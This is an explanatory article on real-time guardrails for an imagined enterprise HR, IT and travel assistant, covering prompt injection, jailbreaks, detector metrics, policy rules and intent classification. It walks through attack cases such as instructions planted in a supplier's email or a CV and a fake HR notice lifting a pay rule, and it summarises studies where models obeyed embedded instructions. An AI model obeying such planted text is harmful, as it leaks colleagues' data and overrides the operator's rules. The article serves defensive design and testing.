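# Real-time guardrails for enterprise chatbots: detecting shifts in user intent and blocking prompt injection

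## What a guardrail is and what it has to stop

An enterprise assistant is a chatbot that a company offers to its employees or customers. It runs on a large language model, a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A guardrail is a check outside that model. It reads the messages, documents and answers that pass through the assistant during a conversation, and it can block, change or flag them. Some guardrails are plain rules, such as a pattern that matches bank account numbers. Others use a small classifier trained on examples of attacks, or a second language model prompted to judge whether a text breaks a stated rule.

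The example throughout is an imaginary assistant that employees use for questions about HR, IT and travel. It searches internal documents, reads the employee's email and opens helpdesk tickets. The company that runs it, the operator, has its own rules for what the assistant may and may not do, called the deployment policy. Under this policy, the assistant may explain pay bands (the salary range for each grade), but it may not reveal what a named colleague earns.

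### The parts of an assistant

The model usually comes from an outside provider. The operator adds a system prompt, which comes at the start of every conversation, says what the assistant is for and includes the rule about pay. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the software around it sends the conversation history, meaning the whole session so far, with each new message. A session is an ordered series of turns, each made up of one user message and the assistant's reply. Retrieved documents are passages that the software finds by search and pastes into the model's input. Tools are programs that the model can call by writing a request in a fixed format. The software runs the program and pastes in the result, called the tool output.

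Suppose an employee asks the company chatbot what she may spend on a hotel in Lyon. The software sends the model the system prompt, the chat history and her question. The model responds with a search request. The software runs the search, adds the passages it found in the travel policy and sends everything again, and the model writes the answer. The text sent to the model now includes words from the operator, the employee and whoever last edited the travel page. If she had asked about her inbox, it could include words from anyone who knows her email address.

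### One stream of text

All of this reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens. Special markers divide the sequence into roles (system, user, assistant, tool), and the model is supposed to give the system prompt the highest priority and tool output the lowest. But the markers are tokens too, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

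In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much role markers affect the way four open models represent text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each role's markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. Then they put real user messages inside tool markers, which is roughly the situation when an email contains a command. The classifier still gave the text a 76 to 88% probability of being user text and at most 20% of being tool output, which shows that how the text sounded had more influence than its markers.

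A model can mistake data for instructions even without an attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which the open model Phi-3-medium acted as an email client, with an explicit order never to act on requests inside emails. When told to summarise a friendly email about a team-building event that asked its reader to send back a confirmation, the client sent the confirmation. The researchers also propose a way to measure this fault. They put a stray question, such as what a group of crows is called, once among the instructions and once among the data. The score is the share of cases where the model ignores the question as data, out of those where it answers it as an instruction. None of the models they tested scored high.

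Those models date from 2024, and newer ones differ a good deal from each other. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on harmless instructions that no single reply could satisfy together, such as different spellings for the same field name. It moved the same sentences between the system prompt, the user's message, a tool result and a saved note. When the operator's rule came first and a contradicting line came later, every Qwen model usually broke the rule. Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning switched off, followed the operator in about 6% of such conflicts. OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the operator's rule in most of the conflicts in which they acted. By the paper's keyword count, at most 2.92% of replies mentioned the conflict or hedged about it. The conflicts were over formatting, tool order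 and the like, not attacks, and the paper tested no proprietary models.

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, did include proprietary models. All three work for HiddenLayer, a security vendor, so they have some interest in finding weaknesses. Across 32 model configurations, models followed the operator's rule over a conflicting user request in 84.6% of cases on average, but ignored instructions inside tool output in only 69.6%. On comparable tasks without a conflict, the success rates were 96.6% and 98.3%, so difficulty with the tasks themselves explains little of the gap. Models kept to permitted topics and opinions 93.8% of the time, but to limits on disclosure only 82.0% of the time, which suggests that the company's assistant would stick to HR, IT and travel more reliably than it would keep salaries confidential.

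The averages obscure large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all the planted instructions in tool output, while Qwen 3 235B resisted 5.4%. But the test used a fixed set of scenarios built from templates, whereas an attacker whose first wording fails can try another.

### The name, and the cure that does not carry over

Several people found this weakness in 2022. Preamble reported it confidentially to OpenAI on 3 May, according to the company's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). On 13 May, the Twitter user @himbodhisattva wondered about "a prompt-injection attack" in a tweet that Willison (2025) credits with coining the term. The term caught on in September, after Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3 was supposed to translate a text but followed an instruction inside it instead. A day later,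 Willison proposed the same name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), by analogy with SQL injection.

All of these examples are direct prompt injection, in which a user types a message meant to override the operator's instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker needs no access to the assistant and instead plants instructions in a web page or email for somebody's assistant to read. The paper demonstrates the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, even with text that a human visitor to the page could not see.

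Prompt injection resembles SQL injection but may not have the same kind of fix. In SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and the database runs a command the visitor has included in that text. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the command's structure first and then inserting the visitor's text as a value, which the database cannot run. In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but in April 2023 he added a note that it looked extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, with current designs. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says this is because a database treats commands and values as different things, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

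Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to make a theorem of it. Imagine the best possible classifier, one that looks at the model's internal representation of some text and guesses whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both sources are equally common, its error rate is

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

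where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sources produce identical distributions of representations and 1 when the distributions never overlap. Only at TV = 1 does the error vanish. At the model's input some overlap is certain, because the word "answer" becomes the same vector whoever typed it. Deeper in the network, where each representation also reflects the surrounding text, the three researchers assume an overlap without proving one, and that is the soft spot in the argument. Even with the assumption, the formula says only that the error is above zero. One in a million would satisfy it.

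The single stream is also a design choice. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) describes two small models, of 4 and 7 billion parameters, trained with separate streams for the different sources. On nearly every injection benchmark, attacks succeeded less often against them than against the same models with one stream. Some attacks still succeeded, but the result is evidence that the weakness is not inevitable.

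### Refusals, permissions and guardrails

Suppose an employee asks what Helen Marsh in accounts earns. The model might refuse because of its training. Providers train their models to refuse requests that almost any customer would want refused, such as help with building a weapon, and this training is part of the model's weights in every deployment. It does not cover one company's pay rule, which reaches the model only as a sentence in the system prompt. It also does not help much with prompt injection, where, as Zverev and colleagues point out, the problem is the source of a request, and the request itself may be harmless. For example, the model should follow "Send a confirmation" when it comes from the user, but not when it appears in an email.

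An access permission, by contrast, does not depend on how a question is phrased. If the search tool runs with the employee's own rights, it cannot return the salary file. David C recommends that designers rely more on such constraints, which do not depend on a language model, than on keeping hostile text out. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) states more bluntly that the model cannot enforce the separation of control from data, so something outside it must. Pant and colleagues likewise exempt from their theorem any system in which an external program decides which tool calls run.

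Permissions don't stop an attack that uses only actions the user is allowed to take. A payroll officer can open the salary file and create tickets. If an email in her inbox gets the assistant to copy the file into a ticket, each step falls within her permissions. False information can also do damage without containing any instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) raises the case of data that corrupts what an assistant passes to its tools. At the company, that might be a wrong address in a travel document that the assistant copies into a ticket.

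A guardrail checks content. It can hold back an answer that pairs a name with a salary, whoever asked, and it can flag an email that appears to address the assistant instead of the employee. Unlike a trained refusal, it can apply the company's own rules. It makes errors because it has to judge wording that an attacker may have chosen. A guardrail that is itself a language model is also vulnerable to prompt injection. Willison's September 2022 post included an example from Marco Buono of a text that got an injection detector to report nothing by instructing it to do so.

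### Five problems in one assistant

The mildest problem a guardrail has to stop is an *off-purpose request*, such as an employee asking the assistant to write his daughter's history essay. The company did not set up the assistant for this and may not want to pay for it or be responsible for the result, even though there is no attacker and the essay contains nothing dangerous.

A *policy violation* need not involve an attacker either. Suppose a manager preparing next year's budget asks for a summary of the last salary review. She wants totals, but the assistant lists each person's name and pay. The answer violates policy even though her request was reasonable, so a check that examines only incoming messages would probably miss it.

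In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker. For example, an employee might want a convincing email to trick colleagues into revealing their passwords. The model's training would normally make it refuse, so he disguises the request as something innocent until the model writes the email. The attempt becomes a jailbreak when one or more messages get the model to produce something that its training or the deployment policy forbids.

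In a *direct injection*, the user is again the attacker, and he targets the operator's instructions. The employee writes a fake notice from the HR department saying the pay rule has been lifted, then asks for Helen Marsh's salary. If the assistant gives it to him, the injection has also produced a jailbreak, so the two categories overlap. Willison (2024) objected to people using the terms interchangeably. By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking attacks a model's safety filters, while prompt injection attacks an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. But according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two standard catalogues of threats, OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, file jailbreaking under prompt injection, so a vendor's figure for "prompt injection" may cover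 either or both.

In an *indirect injection*, the attacker is someone other than the user. For example, a supplier sends an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant to look up salaries and put them in a ticket that the supplier will receive. The employee then asks the assistant to summarise her morning's mail. Her message is harmless, so a guardrail that reads only what users type won't detect the attack. David C describes a similar case in which a job applicant hides instructions in a CV for the screening system to approve him for interview.

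Any of these can also build up over several turns that are each unremarkable on their own. This happens through intent drift, in which a session's effective goal moves away from the one it began with.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A detector is a model or rule that scores a text for one kind of problem and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Somebody has to choose that threshold. Suppose the company tests an injection detector at two thresholds on 1,000 emails, 100 with planted instructions and 900 without. The counts are invented.

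| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injections flagged (true positives) | 80 | 92 |
| Injections missed (false negatives) | 20 | 8 |
| Harmless emails flagged (false positives) | 18 | 90 |
| Harmless emails passed (true negatives) | 882 | 810 |

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%, at the higher threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 18 of 900, or 2%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80 of 98, or about 82%. Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are, and a real mailbox will hold far fewer than the one in ten in this sample.

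Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches 12 more injections and stops 72 more harmless emails. The true-positive rate rises to 92%, the false-positive rate rises to 10%, and precision drops to about 51%. F1 folds precision and recall into a single number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 falls from 0.81 to 0.65 at the lower threshold. But F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, so the lower threshold may not be worse for a company that fears one leaked salary file more than seventy delayed emails.

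AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item (counting a tie as half), so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors but can mislead someone choosing one to install, because much of the area comes from false-positive rates of 20, 50 or 80%, which no company would accept in an email filter. Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. The true-positive rate at a stated false-positive rate, such as the 80% at 2% in the table, is more useful for choosing a detector.

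## Writing the rules and recognising what a single message asks for

The company's rule against revealing what a named colleague earns fits in one sentence. An HR officer could apply it as written because she knows that a bonus counts as pay and that saying a colleague earns "more than you" reveals something about their pay, but for a guardrail, somebody has to write these details down.

In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for automated checking and kept those that had a single constraint, had a clear meaning and were possible for a checker to apply. One of their rules is "Do not submit a form without filling mandatory fields". A rule such as "Handle pay information responsibly" would meet none of these criteria.

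### The pay rule in full

Written for a checker, the pay rule might look like this:

- Prohibited act: the assistant must not give information about the pay of an identifiable person. Pay means salary, bonus, overtime and shares. Giving information includes stating a figure or a range, comparing two people's pay, and confirming or denying a guess.
- Exceptions: (a) the user's own pay; (b) the pay of someone the user manages, while a pay review is open; (c) figures the company has published, such as the chief executive's pay in the annual report.
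- Evidence: a reply that connects a person with an amount, a range or a comparison. A person is identifiable from a name, from a job title that only one person holds, or from membership of a group of fewer than five. The checker must read the reply together with the question, because "No" reveals something if the question was whether Helen Marsh earns over £50,000.

The borderline examples settle cases that the definitions leave open. The user in these examples is an ordinary employee with no direct reports.

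| Reply | Breaks the rule? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Grade 6 runs from £38,000 to £46,000." | No | A pay band, with no person attached |
| "Helen Marsh is grade 6, which runs from £38,000 to £46,000." | Yes | The same band, now tied to a person |
| "I can't tell you what Helen Marsh earns." | No | A name and the word "earns", but no information |
| "I can't tell you, but it's less than that." | Yes | It narrows down the user's guess |
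| "The twelve people in accounts average £41,000." | No | The group is large enough |
| "You and the other payroll clerk average £35,000." | Yes | The user can work out her colleague's pay from her own |
| "Helen Marsh claimed £310 for her hotel." | No | An expense claim is outside this rule |

Somebody in HR may well disagree with the second row, and it's better to have that argument before launch. The last row may break another rule about expenses. If so, that rule should be written separately.

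Examples meant to show a rule being broken can actually comply with it, and this is easy to overlook. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write altered rules meant to make an assistant misbehave, and found that some of them still satisfied the original rules. For example, an assistant that always offers two options still complies with a rule to offer at most three.

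The pay rule applies to the assistant's replies, so an employee who asks what Helen Marsh earns hasn't broken it. The assistant should decline to answer, and there is no reason to log a violation against the employee.

### Facts that the conversation does not contain

A checker can often recognise the prohibited act from the text, but the exceptions are harder to check because nothing in the conversation proves that the user is Helen Marsh or her manager. The sample business rules in *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) differ in the same way. A checker can apply "Do not give discounts" by reading only the assistant's words, but to apply "Only authorize returns for orders placed in the last 60 days" it needs the order date, which a customer can lie about.

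A model may accept such a claim because it sounds plausible. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated conversation in which the founder of a start-up wants to store voice recordings from people's homes without asking for consent each time. He says his boss thinks a research exemption covers them. The chatbot replies that the claim needs verification, but then assumes it is true and describes a database for the recordings.

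The company's software should therefore look up the facts and give them to the checker. The software can identify the logged-in user, and the HR system records who manages whom and whether a pay review is open. If the line "user manages Helen Marsh: no" appears beside the conversation, a judge model (a language model prompted to apply a rule) does not need to assess whether the user's story is true. For exception (b), ordinary code can decide without a model.

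Code is also the better choice for counting and adding. One policy in Hoover and colleagues' test requires the assistant to transfer a customer who has said "representative" four times, but no sooner. Wen and colleagues describe a shopping agent that may buy one cake and spend at most $200. Each purchase can be fine by itself even when together they break the rule.

### Why guards trained on harm categories miss company rules

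Many ready-made guardrail models were trained on a fixed list of harms such as violence, hate speech and self-harm. A polite reply that reveals a colleague's salary has little in common with those harms. Hoover and colleagues cite Air Canada, which had to honour refunds its chatbot had mistakenly offered customers. Promising a refund isn't harmful in general, so a list of general harms wouldn't include it.

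Wen and colleagues measured the gap with PolicyGuardBench. They started from 733 logs of a web agent, a program that operates websites for its user, working on shopping sites, a forum, a map and a code-hosting service. GPT-4o drafted rules from the logs, and the researchers curated them down to 2,195. The benchmark contains about 60,000 pairs of a rule and a log, and in 42.4% of them the log violates the rule. People labelled a sample of the pairs, and the open model gpt-oss-120B imitated their labelling for the rest.

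Three of the four versions of Llama Guard, Meta's series of safety classifiers, scored almost exactly the same as a guard that flagged every pair, which would have an accuracy of about 42% and an F1 of about 0.60. The other, Llama Guard 2, had an accuracy of 58% and an F1 of 0.002, so it flagged almost nothing. In PBSuite, a test built on simulated conversations about company rules, a content-moderation model likewise flagged almost none of the violations.

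General language models did much better once they were large enough, or once the researchers had trained them for the task:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | F1 | Time per example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 42.5% | 0.60 | 165 ms |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 60.7% | 0.28 | 44 ms |
| Qwen3 Instruct | 4 billion | 69.0% | 0.53 | 26 ms |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 4 billion | 90.1% | 0.88 | 23 ms |
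| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 89.6% | 0.88 | 51 ms |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 90.5% | 0.89 | 305 ms |
| Qwen3 Instruct | 235 billion | 88.7% | 0.87 | 3,640 ms |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | undisclosed | 89.8% | 0.87 | 1,238 ms |

Training the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the benchmark's own examples produced PolicyGuard-4B and raised accuracy by 21 points. Some of that gain may come from learning patterns specific to the model that labelled the data. But when Wen and colleagues left one kind of website out of the training, accuracy on that kind still averaged 90.8%, against 93.3% on the kinds included. The ranking of models with accuracy near 90% means little, because people who relabelled 287 pairs agreed with the benchmark only 89.8% of the time.

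The researchers also cut logs short after one to five actions to test whether a guard could anticipate a violation. PolicyGuard-4B was right 91.0% of the time after one action and 81.9% after five. They suggest that the first action often reveals what the agent is going to do. A simpler explanation is that there are few violations to find after one action. Llama 3.2 also scored 90.9% after one action, even though it missed most violations in the complete logs, and then fell to 56.9%.

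All of this concerns clicks and form entries, which leave less room for interpretation than a chat. The improvement in use was also modest. When PolicyGuard-4B checked a web agent's actions before they took effect, the share of tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule rose from 10.2% to 16.3%.

### A guard that reads the policy

PolicyGuard-4B receives the rule together with the log, so an operator can change the rule without retraining the guard. DynaGuard works the same way for chat, but takes a whole policy at once. To train it, Hoover and colleagues wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with language models and combined these into 40,000 policies. Other language models then wrote conversations in which an assistant kept to a policy or broke it. GPT-4o labelled each conversation against one rule at a time, because general models judge most reliably that way. DynaGuard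 learned the harder task of checking a conversation against all of a policy's rules at once.

The test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations based on handwritten descriptions. Its rules don't occur in the training data, and its policies have a median of ten rules each. The 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard reached an F1 of 73.1 (out of 100), GPT-4o-mini 70.1 and Llama Guard 3 13.1. Llama Guard 3 scored this low even though the researchers had given it the policy as a custom category. On six standard safety tests, Llama Guard 3 averaged 72.1.

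Most of DynaGuard's advantage seems to come from its training examples. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 26.7 on DynaBench before any training, 33.3 after training on safety data alone and 75.4 after training on the custom policies. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 73.1 when it wrote out its reasoning before the verdict and 72.5 when it didn't, so skipping that step to shorten an employee's wait lowers the score only slightly.

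DynaGuard can also explain which rule a reply broke. When Hoover and colleagues passed these explanations back to a small chat model and let it try again, its accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. The other guards they tried this with did not improve the model's accuracy.

### Exceptions, conditions and similar rules

Zhang and colleagues object that many DynaBench rules are closer to style instructions, such as "Never use emojis", than to a safety policy. Their own benchmark has 1,000 simulated conversations, averaging about 13 turns, each with three versions of a policy. The simplest version averages 16 independent rules, about half of which are distractors that concern the same topic but don't apply. The middle version adds exceptions, which can excuse a breach, and conditions, which can turn an acceptable reply into a breach. The hardest expresses this kind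 of policy in invented concepts, so a model has to rely on the definitions it is given.

The guard must name exactly the rules that the conversation broke, typically five to seven, and a single error fails the whole case. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 54.0% of cases at the simplest level, 35.3% with exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% with invented concepts. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58.1%, 30.4% and 13.7% at the same levels. Counted rule by rule, GPT-5.5's errors made up 10.3% of all the rules listed by either it or the answer key at the simplest level, and 30.8% at the hardest. There is no human score for comparison.

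Many errors at the simplest level came from matching words without checking who said them or whether the speaker was denying them. A model might treat a claim as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had only reported it. The refusal in the pay table, "I can't tell you what Helen Marsh earns", would be easy to misjudge by matching words alone. When a rule had an exception, models tended to rely on one phrase that resembled the exception and miss the surrounding text that ruled it out.

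Checking one rule at a time greatly helped smaller guards. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an OpenAI model built to apply custom policies, found the exact set in 2.0% of the middle-level cases when it checked the whole policy at once, and in 42.3% when it checked each rule separately. GPT-5.5 improved from 35.3% to 51.5% at that level but did slightly worse at the simplest one. For these runs, Zhang and colleagues had already identified which parts of the policy mattered for each rule. An operator can do the same by writing exceptions (a) to (c) directly under the pay rule instead of in an appendix. This method requires one model call for every rule.

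Even when it checked one rule at a time, DynaGuard found the exact set in only 6.5% of the simplest cases and almost never at the other levels. This measure is stricter than DynaBench's, which requires only a verdict on the whole conversation, but GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B scored 46.5% under the same conditions. A guard that accepts any policy may still do well only on policies similar to those it was trained on.

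CompliBench more closely resembles an enterprise setting. Yang and colleagues started with real companies' guidelines and simulated 318 customer-service conversations of about 17 turns each for an airline, a healthcare provider and an insurer. They planted violations by secretly replacing some of the assistant's guidelines with altered ones, so they knew which turns were wrong. For every turn, a judge model had to name the guideline that applied and decide whether the assistant had broken it.

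GPT-5 caught 78 to 84% of the violating turns, depending on the industry, and got every turn right in 28 to 47% of conversations. Gemini 3 Pro caught 91 to 95% of the violating turns. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model that a company might choose for live checks, caught 15 to 27%. The rates would probably be higher for ordinary mistakes, because the researchers kept an altered guideline only if another language model had missed the violation it caused.

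Small models could learn this task too. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model caught 26 to 32% of violations at first. After training on 1,400 airline examples, it caught 87 to 89%, including in healthcare and insurance.

Yang and colleagues reviewed GPT-5's mistakes by hand and found that most came from choosing the wrong guideline, which accounted for 57% of the errors on compliant turns and 70% of those on violations. In one conversation, the assistant transferred a caller to a human agent and then said a polite goodbye. GPT-5 judged the goodbye under the guideline about transfers instead of the one about ending calls. This did no harm there, but GPT-5 could miss a violation in the same way if the message happens to satisfy a related rule. If the company has one rule about pay and another about personal data, it should define where each one ends.

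### From a message to an intent

The rules so far mostly concern what the assistant does. A guardrail can act earlier if it recognises the user's intent, meaning what the user wants. An operator normally defines a list of intents, which for this assistant might be HR question, IT problem and travel query. There are three common ways to assign a message to an intent.

The cheapest uses an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The operator collects example messages for each intent, computes their embeddings and trains a small classifier on them. For a new message the classifier produces a score s for each intent and converts the scores into probabilities:

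probability of intent i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

For "Can I claim back the hotel deposit?" the probabilities might be 0.81 for travel, 0.14 for HR and 0.05 for IT. They always add up to 1, so even a request for a history essay gets an intent from the list. Recognising an out-of-scope request, one that fits none of the intents, takes an extra step.

A fine-tuned small model learns more from the same examples because training adjusts the language model itself as well as the classifier on top. It can also take two texts together as input, such as the system prompt and the user's message, and learn to predict whether one is relevant to the other.

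The third way is to give a judge model the policy, the list of intents and the message, and have it return the intent, any relevant rule and the words it based its answer on. This needs no training examples, and a change to the policy takes effect immediately. But it usually costs more and takes longer, and an attacker can address instructions to the judge.

Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, compared versions of all three for Singapore's Government Technology Agency. The task was to decide whether a message was off-topic for a given system prompt. GPT-4o wrote the 17,201 test pairs, about half of them off-topic.

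| Method | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity between the two embeddings | 97% | 42% |
| Embeddings, compared with six examples | 94% | 63% |
| Fine-tuned small model, texts read separately | 99% | 95% |
| Fine-tuned small model, texts read together | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 95% | 99% |

The fine-tuned models needed about 0.03 seconds per message on a modest graphics card. Their scores are less impressive than they appear, because half the test messages were off-topic, a share few workplaces would see. Precision and recall of 99% on such a test imply a false-positive rate of about 1%. If only 5% of messages were off-topic, precision would drop to about 84%. The fine-tuned models had also trained on other messages written by GPT-4o, which are probably tidier than what employees type.

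Results on real messages were much worse. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) used 6,492 messages from users of a commercial dialogue system, which people had sorted into 42 intents. With a fine-tuned language model making the final decision on every message, the system caught 69.8% of out-of-scope requests, up from 40.3% before fine-tuning, and 50.8% of its out-of-scope alarms were correct. The task was also harder than the Singapore test because the system had to pick the right intent as well. Still, a company that expects 99% may find that three in ten out-of-scope requests get through and half the alarms are false.

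### When the classifier is unsure

The system that Zaera and colleagues built sends only some messages to a large language model. A small classifier first picks an intent. A second program then tries to reconstruct the message's embedding from those of the training examples, and a large error means that the message is unlike anything the classifier has learned. If the error passes a threshold, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model either chooses among the classifier's top three intents or declares the request out of scope.

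The researchers taught Llama to choose "out of scope" using only in-scope messages. They offered three wrong intents for each message and made "out of scope" the right answer. On the commercial data, overall F1 was 0.852 at the threshold that sent the fewest messages to Llama and 0.850 when every message went to Llama, so the extra calls did not improve F1.

A method that catches more out-of-scope messages can be much worse at identifying the intent of legitimate ones. On messages from an online gaming company, about 68% of which were out of scope, an earlier method caught 95% of the out-of-scope messages but identified the intent of only 41% of the legitimate requests. Zaera and colleagues' method caught 75% and identified the intent of 56% of the legitimate requests. Their method is the better choice for an HR assistant, where most questions are presumably legitimate.

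Even a larger model can't resolve the ambiguity in a message like "Sort out my Lyon booking", which could mean changing the booking or cancelling it. A clarifying question is worthwhile when two readings are both likely and would lead the assistant to do different things, particularly if one of those actions is hard to reverse. If both readings lead to the same page of the travel policy, the assistant should just answer. A clarifying question is a poor way to find out whether someone means harm, since a dishonest user will pick the innocent option.

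### One question, two intents

Two employees might each ask the assistant, "How do I get round the login timeout?" One asks because the expenses system logs him out after ten minutes and he keeps losing half-finished claims. The other asks because a colleague has left herself logged in on a shared computer, and he wants her session to last until she has gone home.

Both requests have the same topic, so a topic classifier will correctly label them as IT problems. Their purposes differ, since one employee wants to keep his work and the other wants to use somebody else's account. Malice is separate from both topic and purpose. A third employee might install a program that fakes mouse movements so that her own computer never locks. She means no harm, but she is breaking the security policy.

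No classifier can separate these people by a sentence they all typed. An injection detector would find nothing either, because none of them is trying to override the assistant's instructions. The company can instead write its rule about the answer. The assistant may explain how to save a draft and how to ask IT for a longer timeout, but not how to defeat the lock. This gives the first employee what he needs without giving the second anything he can use. If a later message mentions a colleague's computer, the purpose becomes clearer, but only a check that covers both messages can detect it.

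### A bank that checks, classifies and then acts

Ryt Bank, a licensed bank in Malaysia, lets customers make payments by chatting with an assistant. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how each message passes through a guardrail, an intent classifier and a component that prepares the action for the customer to confirm. All three run on the same in-house language model with fewer than 10 billion parameters, plus a small set of additional weights for each task.

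The guardrail's prompt lists categories such as violent crime, privacy, politics and attempts to extract the system's instructions. Most are general harms, with some added for a bank. The guardrail returns a verdict, the category and a message for the customer. When a new jailbreak appears, the team first adds a phrase to the prompt, which takes hours, and later trains the guardrail on the jailbreak.

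The classifier sorts messages that pass into six intents: payment, transaction history, account details, spending insights, general questions about the bank, and chat, which covers off-topic messages. It was trained on about 100,000 anonymised examples full of typos and mixed languages, so it recognises "tsfr 200 to bank acc" as a payment. It classifies the latest message and uses earlier ones only to resolve ambiguity. If the intent remains unclear, it sets a flag and writes a clarifying question.

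For a payment, the next component extracts the recipient, bank, account number, amount and reference, and asks for whatever is missing. The bank's ordinary software then checks the balance, the transfer limits and the rules against money laundering. No language model decides these outside facts. Finally, the customer sees a summary and must approve, edit or decline it. Larger payments also require a second form of identification, such as a fingerprint.

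When Chua and colleagues wrote, the assistant had more than 50,000 users and handled about 80,000 transactions a month. They tested it on 2,000 conversations, which a language model drafted and experts revised, but published the results only as normalised scores comparing their model with four others, with no separate error rates for the guardrail or the classifier. They report that false statements appeared in fewer than 1.5% of cases in the production logs, mostly in answers to general questions.

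Because of the confirmation step, a misclassified intent does fairly little harm. If the classifier mistakes a question for a payment, the customer sees a transfer she never wanted and declines it. The company's assistant could also ask for confirmation before it opens a ticket. Confirmation wouldn't work for the pay rule, because an employee who has read Helen Marsh's salary in a summary already knows it.

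## Placing the checks and limiting what the assistant can do

Ryt Bank checks each incoming message and asks the customer to confirm each payment before it goes through. Between receiving a message and acting on it, the company's assistant also reads documents and email, which may be written by people with no part in the conversation. Its software can therefore run checks in more places, and each check receives different text.

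### One request from start to finish

Suppose an employee writes: "My hotel in Lyon costs £190 a night. Is that within the limit? If not, open a ticket to ask for an exception." The model searches the travel policy, finds a limit of £160, opens the ticket, reads the helpdesk's response and tells her what it has done.

A check on the *user message* can catch an off-purpose request, a fake notice from HR or a familiar jailbreak, but it often receives only the latest message. The small guardrail model in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) judges only the final turn, and Goehausen and Sousa (2026) tested the detector in *GATE AI* on each message without its history. If an employee asks about Helen Marsh's salary and then writes "Roughly, then?", a check that receives only the second message can't detect that he is still asking about her salary.

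This is also the last point at which the company can keep its own data from an outside model provider, because the provider already has the data by the time it returns an answer. *SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer who pastes an error report into a chatbot without noticing that it contains a live API key, a password that one program uses with another. The SafeGPT system blocks the message and prompts him to replace the key. On 60 synthetic prompts containing personal data, its checks on incoming messages caught 66.7% by themselves, and its checks on answers caught 15.0%.

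A check on the *retrieved document* can catch an indirect injection because it covers whatever the last editor of the travel page wrote, but only if the software sends it the page. Oblakov and colleagues explicitly exclude instructions in documents that their guard never receives. Policy pages change rarely, so the company can check each one when somebody edits it, without making the employee wait. It can check email on arrival. These early checks run without the employee's question, which may make it harder to tell whether "Send the form to the travel desk" is advice to a human reader or a command to the assistant.

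The check on the *tool call* receives the name of the tool and the values the model has generated for it, such as the helpdesk queue and the text of the ticket. This is the last chance to prevent an action. The check also needs the employee's message, because a ticket containing last year's salary review may be well formed even though the employee asked only for a hotel exception.

The *tool output* might be a ticket number and a list of similar tickets that colleagues wrote. Any of those tickets could contain a planted instruction. Unlike the travel page, this text didn't exist before the request, so the check has to run while the employee waits. The check can also remove pay data that the helpdesk should not have returned, before the model reads it.

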